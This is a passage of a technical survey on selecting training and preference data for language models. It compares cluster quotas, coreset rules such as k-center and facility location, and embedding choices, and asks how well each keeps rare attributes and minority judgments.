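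Experiments on average performance give little guidance about how many clusters to use. In *OnceSelect*, Dong, Pu and colleagues (2026) tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 clusters on a collection of 625,000 image-and-text instructions. Models trained on the selected 15% reached 98.2%, 97.3%, 99.2% and 97.2% of full-data performance, with no steady trend. Wang and colleagues compared 20, 50 and 100 adjustable quotas. Using 100 worked best on most targets, but 20 worked best for general visual understanding. The gains for the two targets they quantify were under half a point, with one training run per setting. Neither comparison measured rare attributes.

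### Choosing within a cluster

Quotas set how many examples come from each cluster, and the rule for filling them determines which ones. If a team takes the highest-scoring tenth of every cluster, the quotas are still proportional, but carriers may be less likely than other examples to be selected. If only one carrier in 20 is selected, the expected number from the example pool drops from 21 to 10.5. Every cluster still keeps its exact share of the sample, so a chart of those shares before and after selection would not show the loss.

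OnceSelect combines proportional quotas with this kind of choice. Dong and colleagues embedded each image with its instruction, leaving out the response, and formed 128 clusters. They then trained a small classifier to recognise the clusters from their most typical members. Within each cluster, the method shortlists twice as many examples as the quota needs, choosing those the classifier is least confident about. It fills the quota from this shortlist with a determinantal point process, a random draw that makes sets of similar examples unlikely.

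The result was 99.2% of full-data performance with 15% of the data, compared with 95.7% for random selection. But the shortlist covers only about 30% of each cluster and the rest can't be selected, so the theorem doesn't apply to OnceSelect, even with proportional quotas. An attribute that makes an example unusual for its cluster, such as a rare request, could well become more common in the selected data. A 79-year-old's age would probably make little difference, because the classifier receives almost the same embedding for both runners.

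When Dong and colleagues shortlisted the most confident examples instead, performance was 97.4%, still better than random selection. The two shortlists share no examples, so an attribute concentrated at one end of the confidence scale could be common in one selection and missing from the other, even though their average scores differ by less than two percentage points.

Scores can still be worth using. In CLIVO, replacing random draws with a ranking by estimated influence on training, while keeping the quotas fixed, raised the average over the four targets from 69.20 (three runs) to 69.59 (one run). The gain is small, and ranking gives up the known, positive chance of selection that random draws give every example in a cluster. A team that cares about rare attributes might reasonably prefer the random draw.

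### Adding labels to the clusters

A team can also stratify by labels that the embeddings may not reflect. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this with data for training a language model to judge answers. Each record had a question, two answers and a score for each answer, making the data similar to preference pairs. They sorted the records into 16 topic clusters by their text embeddings, and used the scores to label each record by difficulty and by which answer won. They then stratified by the combination of cluster, difficulty and winner.

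Sampling across these strata cut 100,000 records to about 7,900. Hard comparisons rose from 6.1% to 16.8% of the data, and ties from 1.1% to 3.9%. Ties are a useful case because they are rare judgments, and two answers of equal quality needn't have similar embeddings. Stratifying by the winner label protected them directly, but although their share rose, their number still fell from about 1,100 to about 310.

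The labels record which answer won but not why, so the sampling gives no special protection to people who prefer cautious answers. Yang and colleagues also removed all comparisons in which both answers were bad, which made up 10.8% of the original data. This is reasonable quality control, but if models answer questions in some dialect badly, that dialect could be common among the discarded comparisons. The paper's ablations remove stages of training but keep the sampling, so they don't show how much the strata contributed to the judge's performance.

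In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) divided the data by type of task instead of topic. They used a classifier to assign each instruction to one of seven categories, such as mathematics, coding or factual questions, and gave each category a quota. Within a category, they made one k-means cluster for each place in the quota and took from each cluster the example with the highest combined score for difficulty and quality. They skipped clusters whose best example was too weak and filled the remaining places with the next-best examples in the category.

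Averaged over five models and 13 benchmarks, training on 100,000 examples chosen by this method from a pool of 707,000 gave better results than training on a random selection or on the full pool. Mirza and colleagues then built a skewed pool of 366,000 examples, with most from two categories and few from the other five. Their method rebalanced the categories in a sample of 25,000, but the model trained on that sample scored slightly lower than one trained on a random sample, a difference that was not statistically significant.

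One possible explanation is that the rare categories had too few good examples to fill their quotas well. A quota can raise a category's share of the sample, but it can't add examples the pool lacks. Mirza and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from a single kind of skew. They also compared the methods by average benchmark scores, so they could have missed a benefit confined to a small group of requests.

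## Coreset selection by distance

Distance-based coreset rules can compare individual examples instead of using cluster quotas. They score each candidate by how much it adds to the examples already selected, so a candidate loses most of its value once a close neighbour is in the set. Three common rules are greedy k-center, facility location and determinantal selection. Each defines a good spread differently, so each favours different parts of the embedding space.

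### Edges, crowds and directions

The k-center problem asks for a selection that leaves no example in the pool far from a selected one. It minimises the covering radius, the largest distance between any example $x_i$ and its nearest selected neighbour:

$$\min_{|S|=k}\;\max_i\;\min_{j\in S} d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $S$ is the selected set and $k$ is its size. Finding the best set is impractical for a large pool, so when Sener and Savarese (2017) chose which images to label in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, they started from a greedy shortcut. It begins with a few selected images and repeatedly adds the image farthest from its nearest selected image. The final radius is at most twice the smallest possible one.

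Because only the largest distance counts, one unusual prompt can affect selection more than a thousand ordinary ones, so greedy k-center favours isolated examples and those at the edges of the pool. Axiotis, Cohen-Addad and colleagues warn in *Data-Efficient Learning via Clustering-Based Sensitivity Sampling* (2024) that it tends to pick outliers, which adds diversity but reduces relevance. Sener and Savarese's full method reduces this tendency by allowing 0.01% of the pool to remain uncovered.

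Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. It maximises the total similarity between every example in the pool and its nearest selected neighbour:

$$\max_{|S|=k}\;\sum_i\;\max_{j\in S} s(x_i,x_j)$$

Every example contributes to this sum, so more of the selected examples come from crowded regions than from sparse ones. The k-medoids method works in nearly the same way, minimising the average distance from an example to the nearest selected one. In *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, Equilbey (2026) compared the two approaches on 2,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. K-center had the smallest covering radius, but it left the average image farther from its nearest selected neighbour than random sampling did.

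Sener and Savarese criticise k-medoids because it "fails to sample the tails of the data distribution". The tails here are thinly populated regions of the embedding space. An attribute that is rare in the pool can still occur in the most crowded region, where k-center takes few examples.

Determinantal selection draws a set at random, with a probability proportional to the determinant of the matrix of similarities between its members. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, so a pair of near-copies is very unlikely to be drawn. For larger sets, the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. This volume shrinks towards zero when one vector is close to a combination of the others, so the method favours vectors that point in different directions. With plain cosine similarity and an encoder that outputs 768 numbers, the method can't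 select more than 768 examples at once, because every larger set has a determinant of zero. Teams that need more can use another similarity function or make separate draws within clusters, as OnceSelect did.

K-center can favor the sparse region of the example pool even more than equal quotas do. Suppose the sparse region takes four times as many balls of a given radius to cover as the dense one. K-center would then take roughly 800 of its 1,000 pairs from the sparse region and 200 from the dense one. If its choices within each region are independent of the attribute, it keeps about 200 × 0.025 + 800 × 0.005 = 9 carriers. A random sample keeps 21 on average, and equal quotas keep 15. If 200 of the 210 carriers were in the sparse region instead, k-center would keep about 80.

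Papers on coresets often call this kind of spread coverage. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of the data distribution within a fixed radius of a selected example. In surveys, by contrast, coverage means whether a part of the population can enter the sample at all. A selection can score 100% on the geometric measure and still include no older runners. Moser and colleagues also note that k-center depends heavily on the quality of the pretrained feature extractor.

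### When two embeddings nearly coincide

The two runners' questions about ibuprofen are 0.19 apart, and the fern prompt is about 1.4 from both. Once k-center has selected the younger runner's prompt, it will not select the older runner's until every other prompt in the pool is within 0.19 of a selected one. K-center uses only distances, so it would treat the older runner's prompt the same way if a dialect, a negation or a spelling mistake put the two prompts 0.19 apart.

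The order in which k-center selects the two runners' prompts depends on chance details. If the selection starts with the fern prompt, k-center takes the younger runner's prompt next because it is farther away than the older runner's (1.407 versus 1.394). That difference of 0.013 is unrelated to how much a model would learn from either prompt.

Greedy k-center works like deduplication with a threshold set by the budget. Apart from the examples it starts with, no two selected examples can be closer together than the final covering radius. If the budget runs out at a radius of 0.5, no two of these examples have a cosine similarity above 0.875.

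The other two rules also take account of how many examples carry the attribute. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 copies of the younger runner's prompt, some copies of the older runner's and one fern prompt. A first pick has already gone to a younger runner, and one place remains:

| Rule | With 10 older runners | With 100 older runners |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy k-center | Fern prompt (distance 1.41 against 0.19) | Fern prompt (distance 1.41 against 0.19) |
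| Greedy facility location | Fern prompt (gain 0.99 against 0.20) | Older runner (gain 1.85 against 0.99) |
| Determinantal draw | Older runner 27% of the time | Older runner 78% of the time |

Each older runner adds only 0.018 to the facility-location total, but 100 of them together add more than the fern prompt does. The determinantal draw gives each older runner a small chance of being selected, and these chances also add up. K-center's choice doesn't depend on how many older runners there are. Facility location and determinantal draws are therefore safer than k-center for a rare attribute inside a dense region, although facility location still drops the attribute when few examples carry it. Some implementations replace the determinantal draw with a greedy search for the set with the largest determinant, which would always select the fern prompt here.

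Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* that a subset chosen by geometric selection can cover the cluster centres and still under-represent attributes such as colour or material. They instead train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding with a small number of active units. An example scores highly for diversity if it activates units that few other examples activate.

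If one of these units responded to advanced age, the older runner's prompt could score highly even though its embedding barely changed. A decodable attribute would then also affect selection. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four image collections and one text collection. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on the full data in less than half the training time. Those results don't show whether the units capture an attribute like age in a preference pool.

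### The guarantee behind k-center

Sener and Savarese justify k-center with a theorem. It limits the difference between a model's average loss on the whole pool and its average loss on the selected examples:

$$\big|\text{pool loss}-\text{selection loss}\big|\;\le\;\delta\,(\lambda^{\ell}+\lambda^{\eta}LC)+\sqrt{\frac{L^2\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the covering radius, $C$ is the number of possible labels and $n$ is the size of the pool. The inequality holds with a probability of at least $1-\gamma$ if the pool is a random sample and three further assumptions are true:

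- For any fixed label, the loss changes by at most $\lambda^{\ell}$ per unit of distance and never exceeds $L$.
- The probability of each label changes by at most $\lambda^{\eta}$ per unit of distance.
- The trained model has zero loss on every selected example.

The proof compares each example in the pool with a nearby selected one. The model has zero loss on the selected example, and the first two assumptions limit how much the loss and the correct label can change between the two examples. The number of selected examples doesn't appear in the bound. As Sener and Savarese note, an extra label helps only if it reduces the covering radius, so selecting the older runner's prompt doesn't improve the bound while some other prompt is farther from the selection.

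An attribute such as age can break the second assumption. Suppose annotators compare a short answer about ibuprofen with a cautious one. They prefer the short answer 90% of the time for the 24-year-old and 20% of the time for the 79-year-old. The probability changes by 0.7 over a distance of 0.19, so $\lambda^{\eta}$ must be at least 3.7. With two labels and a maximum loss of 1, the first term of the bound drops below 1 only if the covering radius is less than 0.14. The two runners' prompts are 0.19 apart, so neither can cover the other within that radius. The guarantee is therefore uninformative for any selection that uses one runner to represent the other.

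If the two prompts had the same embedding, no finite constant would be large enough. Treating the label as random given the embedding would let both prompts share one blended probability, but the third assumption would then fail. Equilbey shows that the proof needs zero loss for every label that could occur at a selected point, including labels that nobody gave. In his counterexample, labels are coin flips and the model predicts the one selected label everywhere. Its training loss is zero and the bound is close to zero for a large pool, but the model is wrong about half the time.

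Preference data has this problem even without hidden attributes. Annotators disagree, and the Bradley–Terry model gives either response some chance of being preferred. Its logistic loss is above zero for all finite scores. The theorem therefore does not apply to a reward model trained in the usual way, though k-center may still work well in practice.

Equilbey also studied image collections where each image has one correct label. He proved that the original bound can be informative only if the radius is smaller than $\Delta/C$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. Reaching that radius would have required selecting every image in both his MNIST pool and a smaller pool of digits. A tighter proof removed the factor $C$, but k-center still needed to select 54% of the smaller pool and 88 to 93% of the MNIST pool, depending on the distance. With that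 many images selected, every image in the pool would already have the same label as its nearest selected neighbour.

K-medoids did better in these experiments. With at most 148 selected images, it gave lower test error than random sampling on both image pools, under every distance Equilbey tried. K-center did worse than random sampling on the MNIST pool with distances that used no labels, but better on both pools when Equilbey retrained a small network after each round. The pools and models were small, so the results are better evidence about the guarantee than about which rule would suit a large preference dataset.

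Even a valid and informative bound limits only the average loss. With a maximum loss of 1, a model that failed completely on all 210 carriers in the example pool and was perfect elsewhere would have an average loss of 0.021.

### Sampling by estimated loss

Axiotis and colleagues replace the covering radius with a random draw. Their method first clusters the pool and measures a model's loss at each cluster centre. It then draws examples independently, with probabilities

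$$p_e \;\propto\; \ell(c_i)+\Lambda_i\lVert e-c_i\rVert^{z}$$

where $e$ is an example, $c_i$ is the centre of its cluster and $\ell(c_i)$ is the loss there. The constant $\Lambda_i$ sets how quickly the loss may change with distance, and $z$ is 2 for k-means. Examples are more likely to enter the sample if they lie far from their centre or if the model does badly at that centre. Each selected example receives a weight of $1/(s\,p_e)$, where $s$ is the number of draws. This is a design weight, with the expected number of draws in place of the inclusion probability.

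The guarantee assumes that, within each cluster, an example's loss differs from the centre's by at most $\Lambda_i\lVert e-c_i\rVert^{z}$. With constant probability, a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ then estimates the pool's total loss to within $\varepsilon$ times that total plus a term for how spread out the clusters are. The labels can have any distribution, and the model needn't reach zero loss. The guarantee covers only the current model's loss, not the loss of a model trained on the sample.

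This assumption also fails for age. Suppose the cluster centre is halfway between the two runners, about 0.096 from each, and the model's loss is 0.2 at the centre and for the younger runner but 2 for the older one. The assumption then requires a $\Lambda_i$ of nearly 200. If the team sets $\Lambda_i$ to 1, the estimated loss is 0.209 for both runners, so both get the same low probability.

This failure is milder than k-center's. Every example with a positive probability can still enter the sample, and the weights keep the estimated total correct on average, whether or not the smoothness assumption holds. But the estimate is less precise, because it jumps whenever the sample includes an older runner. Axiotis and colleagues give an extreme case in which one example, chosen at random, has a loss of 1 and all others have a loss of 0. No method that checks only a small fraction of the pool can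 reliably find that example.

In the paper's tests, the method beat random selection by modest margins. Fine-tuning a small translation model on the 1% it selected from 4.6 million English–German examples gave an accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.59 for a random sample and 0.70 for the full data. With 2,000 clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 81.4% for the loss-based version, 80.9% for random selection and 76.9% for k-center. K-center also did worse than random selection on CIFAR-10 photographs and was almost level with it on MNIST.

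### Ten datasets with misleading correlations

In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and Meta examined how selection affects minority groups. They used eight image datasets and two text datasets in which an irrelevant feature predicts the label. In Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model can learn the background instead of the bird and then fail on the few images that break the pattern.

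The study combined five scores with five selection policies. Three scores came from training a model on the full data:

- EL2N measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct label.
- Uncertainty measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the labels.
- Forgetting counts how often the model learns an example and later gets it wrong.

The other two scores used embeddings. SelfSup is the distance from an example to its nearest k-means centre, and SupProto is the distance to the centre of its class. The policies selected the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples, those nearest the median score, a sample from across the whole range of scores, or a random sample. Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes and gave every model the same number of training steps, which the FairDeDup experiment had not done.

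Dharmasiri and colleagues measured bias as the largest value of $P(a\mid y)/P(a)$, which compares how common a feature $a$ is within a class $y$ with how common it is overall. On Waterbirds, SelfSup selections of 10% had a bias between 1.89 and 2.00, against 1.87 for a random selection. On Urbancars-C, a dataset of cars with co-occurring objects, the bias of SelfSup selections was 1.92 to 1.93, against 1.92 for a random selection. EL2N changed the bias on Urbancars-C much more, from 1.54 for the highest-scoring examples to 2.0 for the lowest-scoring ones. The researchers conclude that embedding scores are less likely to worsen bias.

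Under the covariance identity, an attribute unrelated to the selection keeps its share on average. This fits SupProto's result on Urbancars-C, where it ranked images that broke the pattern with an average precision of 5.2%, against 5.0% for a random ranking. EL2N and uncertainty ranked such images clearly better than chance on all five datasets in this comparison, so policies based on these scores could select or exclude them in large numbers.

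But the rise from 1.87 to 2.00, the top of the Waterbirds range, is more concerning than it looks. With two classes of equal size, the bias level can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when some background never appears with one of the classes. The rarer combination is about 7% as common as the usual one at 1.87, and absent or nearly absent at 2.00. At least one SelfSup policy therefore seems to have removed almost all of one minority group, although the bias level rose by only 7%.

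The study measured the effect on models using worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it handled worst. Some of the results for selections of 40% are shown below, in per cent. The balanced column shows results for a random draw that used the group labels, which are normally unknown, to take equal numbers from each group as far as the data allowed.

| Dataset | Random | Balanced random | EL2N, highest | EL2N, lowest | SelfSup, highest | SelfSup, lowest |
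|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 50.9 | 37.1 |
| Urbancars-C | 52.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 44.0 |
| MetaShift (images) | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 73.3 | 56.9 |
| CelebA hair (images) | 58.9 | 71.1 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 41.7 | 78.9 |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 |

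No selection policy did best on every dataset. Selecting the highest EL2N scores raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points on Waterbirds but lowered it by 14 on CivilComments. On both text datasets, even the balanced sample did worse than an ordinary random one. Balancing the groups evidently doesn't guarantee better results for the worst-off group, at least when it means discarding data from the others.

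The study tested this by fixing the number of examples from each group and varying only which examples were selected. On Waterbirds and Urbancars-C, selecting the examples with the highest EL2N scores in each group gave comparable or lower worst-group accuracy than selecting at random within the same groups, despite identical bias levels. The highest-scoring examples are often mislabelled or very unusual. In very small selections, excluding the top 3% of scores raised the bias but improved worst-group accuracy in several cases where the original policy had failed badly. A retention ratio of 1 therefore does not guarantee that the retained carriers are useful.

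The finding that embedding scores barely changed the bias on Urbancars-C can't be carried over to diversity selection, which these results don't test. SelfSup and SupProto score each example by its distance to a centre, regardless of what else the selection contains. Two near-identical images get nearly the same score, so a policy will usually keep both or drop both. Diversity rules such as k-center, facility location and determinantal selection would tend to keep one.

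### A lower bound for minority groups

A theoretical result seems to point the other way. Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues, in *FairCore*, consider coresets that approximate a single objective for the whole dataset. They state that any such coreset of size $m$ gives group $j$ an excess risk of at least order

$$\frac{\sigma_j^2\,\rho_j}{m},\qquad \rho_j=\frac{n}{n_j}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $n_j$ is the size of the group. If $\sigma_j^2$ stands for the variability within the group, as the notation suggests, this is a familiar quantity. A random sample of $m$ examples contains about $m/\rho_j$ members of the group, and the variance of an average over that many examples is $\sigma_j^2\rho_j/m$. In the example pool, $\rho_j$ is about 48. A random sample of 1,000 keeps 21 carriers, and the formula gives $\sigma_j^2/21$.

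Taken literally, the claim about "any global-objective coreset" is too broad without an assumption about how the coreset divides its places. A rule that ignores groups can still favour one by accident. For example, if most carriers are in the sparse region, k-center would keep about 80 of them under the earlier assumptions. The same variance calculation then gives $\sigma_j^2/80$, well below $\sigma_j^2/21$. The bound makes sense for the worst case, or for rules that give a minority no more than its proportional share.

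Rarity puts a group at risk only if the correct answer for that group also differs from the answer for others. If older and younger runners should get the same answer, the model can learn what it needs for both from younger runners' pairs, and the error for older runners can fall as the whole selection grows. Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about dataset distillation, which replaces a dataset with a small synthetic one. They find that correcting the imbalance between groups does not close the gaps in performance, because the groups also differ in which patterns predict the label.

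FairCore addresses this by approximating the loss for each group as well as for the whole dataset. On three multilingual text benchmarks, with 10% of the data, it raised worst-group accuracy by up to 14.2 percentage points over random sampling and up to 6.5 over the strongest competing method. Average accuracy showed no statistically significant drop across five runs. These text results are encouraging, but the groups must be known in advance, and more groups require a larger coreset.

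### How selection compares with chance

Random selection is a demanding baseline for language-model data. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. In one test, they chose 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, trained Llama 2 7B on them and averaged the results:

| Method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million examples |
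|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across data sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle of the loss range | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed-v2 encoder | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Similarity, GTR encoder | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity, RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

The three loss-based methods did worse than both random baselines, and did even worse with a larger pool. RDS+, which averages the internal vectors of the model the team plans to train, did best.

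None of these methods spreads its selection over the pool. The similarity methods pick examples close to a small set of queries that represent the target task, taking the best match for each query in turn. This can help preserve a rare attribute if the queries include it. But if the only query from an older runner is about ibuprofen, its nearest matches may well be younger runners' questions about ibuprofen.

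In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether closeness to the queries predicts an example's usefulness. They sorted candidates into ten bands by distance, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band and measured its loss on the queries. With RDS+ and an ordinary text encoder, distance predicted the loss poorly, and on some tasks the farthest band gave the lowest loss. Distance predicted the loss reliably only with LESS, which represents each example by its gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model.

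This is a problem for arguments that assume nearby examples have similar effects. Axiotis and colleagues found that a translation example's loss was, on average, much closer to its cluster centre's loss than to a random example's. Both findings can be true, because a tendency within clusters may be too weak to rank a whole pool. Lower loss also didn't always bring better task performance. In the closest band, the ordinary encoder beat LESS on four of the five tasks despite a higher loss on the queries.

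When Nayak and colleagues varied the selection size from 500 to 10,000 examples, random subsets often matched or beat popular methods, especially at the larger sizes. The advantage of LESS also depended on the pool, since RDS+ and the text encoder matched or outperformed it when selecting from a different collection of instructions. Both studies used instruction data and average task scores, so they don't show which method would keep the most carriers in a preference pool.

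Unlike distances between texts, gradients can reflect disagreement between annotators. If two annotators disagree about the same pair of responses, an encoder that reads only the prompt and the responses gives their judgments the same embedding. Under DPO, the gradients of the two judgments point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1, so a diversity rule applied to gradients would strongly favor keeping both. But computing gradients requires a forward and a backward pass through a language model for every candidate. It also requires preference labels, so a team could use gradients to prune labeled pairs but not to choose which prompts to send to annotators.

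## What preference-data pipelines embed

A distance-based rule can only compare what a team passes to the encoder. For preference data, that can be the prompt alone, the prompt with one response, the whole pair, or the difference between the two responses. Each choice excludes different attributes from the comparison.

### Four choices of input

A team that has to choose prompts before anyone has answered or judged them can embed only the prompt. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that the common diversity methods for choosing what to annotate rely mainly on prompts. *Data-DPO* also measures diversity on the input alone, although it has the responses and embeds them for a separate score. When only the prompt is embedded, two pairs with the same prompt have the same embedding, regardless of what the responses were or which one won. The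 older runner's age can still slightly affect the distance between embeddings because it appears in the prompt, but a preference for cautious answers can't.

If one response is added to the prompt before embedding, the embedding also reflects that response's content and style. If it is the preferred response, the embedding contains some trace of what the annotator liked, but nothing about the alternative. A cautious answer chosen over a reckless one gets the same embedding as the same answer chosen over an equally careful but longer one. Responses are also often longer than prompts, so adding one may reduce the influence of a prompt detail, such as an age, on the embedding.

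An embedding of the whole pair reflects the judgment only if it depends on which response was preferred. Averaging the two responses' embeddings gives the same result whichever one was preferred. Joining them with the preferred response first preserves the order, though reversing the judgment may not change the embedding much.

The last option subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. Anything the two responses share tends to cancel, including much of the topic and any personal details in the prompt. A preference for caution over brevity could then produce similar vectors for a question about ibuprofen and one about mortgages.

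In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) used such differences to select 30,000 of 259,000 safety pairs from five datasets. For each response in a pair, they averaged the internal vectors of the model they planned to train, then subtracted one response's average from the other's. They selected pairs with a determinant rule that favoured long difference vectors pointing in varied directions. Training on the selected 11.6% of pairs gave most of the safety improvement of training on all of them, and the selection was better balanced across the five datasets than those of competing methods.

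Before comparing pairs, however, the method squares each coordinate, which removes its sign. In the largest dataset, where the features consist only of these squares, preferring response A to B gives the same features as preferring B to A. The rule would therefore treat opposite preferences from two annotators as duplicates. It also treats the size of the features as a measure of quality, so it could give a low score to a pair of responses that differ only in whether they recommend a medicine. In the other four datasets, it gives less weight to features that are unusual for the dataset, which could count against rare attributes.

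### Ten people judge the same two answers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. One response offers comfort through faith, and the other is secular. Suppose ten annotators compare them. Eight prefer the secular response, and two, both religious, prefer the faith-based one.

Let an invented encoder give the prompt alone the embedding (10, 0), the prompt with the secular response (10, 2), and the prompt with the spiritual response (10, −2). The first number represents the subject and the second how secular the text is. The opposing judgments then have these embeddings:

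| What the team embeds | Secular response preferred | Spiritual response preferred | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| Prompt with preferred response | (10, 2) | (10, −2) | 0.92 |
| Average over both responses | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| Both responses, preferred one first | (10, 2, 10, −2) | (10, −2, 10, 2) | 0.92 |
| Preferred minus rejected | (0, 4) | (0, −4) | −1 |
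| Preferred minus rejected, squared | (0, 16) | (0, 16) | 1 |

When the similarity is 1, semantic deduplication puts all ten judgments in one group and keeps only one, so the disagreement disappears. When the similarity is 0.92, the result depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.90 still puts the judgments in one group, but a threshold of 0.95 splits them into two. Deduplication then keeps one judgment from each group, which exaggerates the disagreement by turning the 80–20 split into 50–50. Embedding the difference also gives 50–50, at any positive threshold.

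Even keeping both judgments doesn't protect religious annotators as a group. Suppose one of the eight people who preferred the secular response is religious but liked its practical advice. In every row of the table, this person's judgment has the same embedding as the other seven, so no rule based on these embeddings can distinguish it from them. The two people who preferred the spiritual response could also have had different reasons, since one might share the faith and the other might have found the response warmer.

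### Information about the annotators

A team can select by annotators' identities and values only if it recorded them separately from the text. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics, though PRISM does. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues, Anthropic's HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people but does not separate the judgments by annotator. PRISM does so for 1,500 people, but it has only 27,172 comparisons and one annotator per prompt. Neither dataset can directly show how different groups judge the same pair of responses.

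When annotator data are available, they can inform the selection. In their statistical review of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose annotators for their expertise, and one that chooses conversations and annotators together to estimate the reward model more precisely. Because this last method is designed for precision rather than representation, it could still select few people from a rare group.

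Another option is to replace the general-purpose encoder with a reward model, whose features are shaped by training on preferences. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) selects comparisons using the last layer of a reward model. It warns that this works only if the features are informative, and leaves open whether embeddings that capture human values differ fundamentally from those that suit text generation. As with any encoder that reads only the text, a response also has the same features whether or not an annotator preferred it.

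Opposite judgments don't always reflect different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. Some rare judgments therefore probably reflect mistakes or passing moods, and a rule that protects every rare judgment will protect those too. A team needs several judgments from the same people, or from people who share a trait, to distinguish mistakes and moods from a group's consistent preference.

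### Information sampling

In *Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models via Data Sampling*, Khera, Ghosh and Dutta (2024) present an early method for selecting alignment data. They trained Mistral-7B with KTO, which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so they split each preference pair into two examples. They ran each prompt and response through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the vector at the last token as the embedding. The embedding did not include the label, and the selection could keep one response from a pair and drop the other.

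They then fitted a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions to the embeddings, reasoning that the data contain desired and undesired conversations. But nothing in the fit makes the distributions correspond to those two groups. The distributions could just as well separate long responses from short ones, or one language from another.

The method scores each example by how much the dataset's total entropy would change without it. This score is $-p\log p$, where $p$ is the exponential of the example's rescaled log-likelihood under the mixture. If the log-likelihoods are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as is usual, $p$ runs from 1 to about 2.72, and the score runs from 0 for the least typical example to about −2.72 for the most typical one. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest keeps the least typical examples, whereas sorting by absolute value keeps the most typical ones. The published algorithm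 selects by "max change in entropy", which could mean either.

If examples with a rare attribute have typical embeddings, selection would discard most of them under the first reading and favour them under the second. Neither reading includes a random step after the fit, so many examples have no chance of being selected.

Khera and colleagues judged the result by overall win rate, with GPT-4o comparing the trained model's answers with reference answers:

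| Dataset | Share kept | Win rate, information sampling | Win rate, random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 3.5% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| OpenAssistant | 10% | 21.7% | 15.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 10% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The method beat random sampling on all three datasets, and on the Anthropic data it also beat training on the full set. These results are good for average quality, but they aren't broken down by attribute. The Anthropic set had 85,074 examples after the split, so keeping 3.5% leaves about 2,980. If 2% of the original examples had some attribute, a random sample of that size would keep on average about 60 of those 1,700 or so examples. The win rate alone can't show whether information sampling kept 60, 600 or none of them.

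### CuratorKIT

CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Lexsi Labs, compares different fields for different types of training data. For preference pairs, its exact deduplication compares the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Its embedding-based deduplication also uses task-relevant fields, but the description of this step doesn't list them.

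Exact deduplication on all three fields keeps opposite judgments as separate records, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses changes the record. But it merges identical judgments by different people. In the example of the ten annotators, it would keep one record for each preference, turning the 80–20 split into 50–50 without using an embedding.

The embedding-based step can also block later attempts to fill gaps in the data, because CuratorKIT saves the embeddings of the examples it accepts and compares later batches with them. Suppose a team notices that older people are missing from its data and collects prompts like the 79-year-old runner's. If the team compares prompts alone, their similarity to the younger runner's prompt is 0.98, which is above the threshold of 0.92 in the library's sample configuration, so the library would reject the new examples.

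The team could find out what was lost, because CuratorKIT records every rejected example with a reason. It can also sample to target shares for any recorded category and warn when a category falls short. Bhattacharjee and colleagues leave the library's main experiments, on quality checks and the recovery of rejected examples, to a companion study. They describe the deduplication and sampling steps but do not report retention by attribute.

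### Skywork-Reward-V2

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained a series of reward models on 26 million of them. They embedded each conversation together with notes written by language models. The notes covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the judgment was, which qualities the user would want, and how to judge that particular pair.

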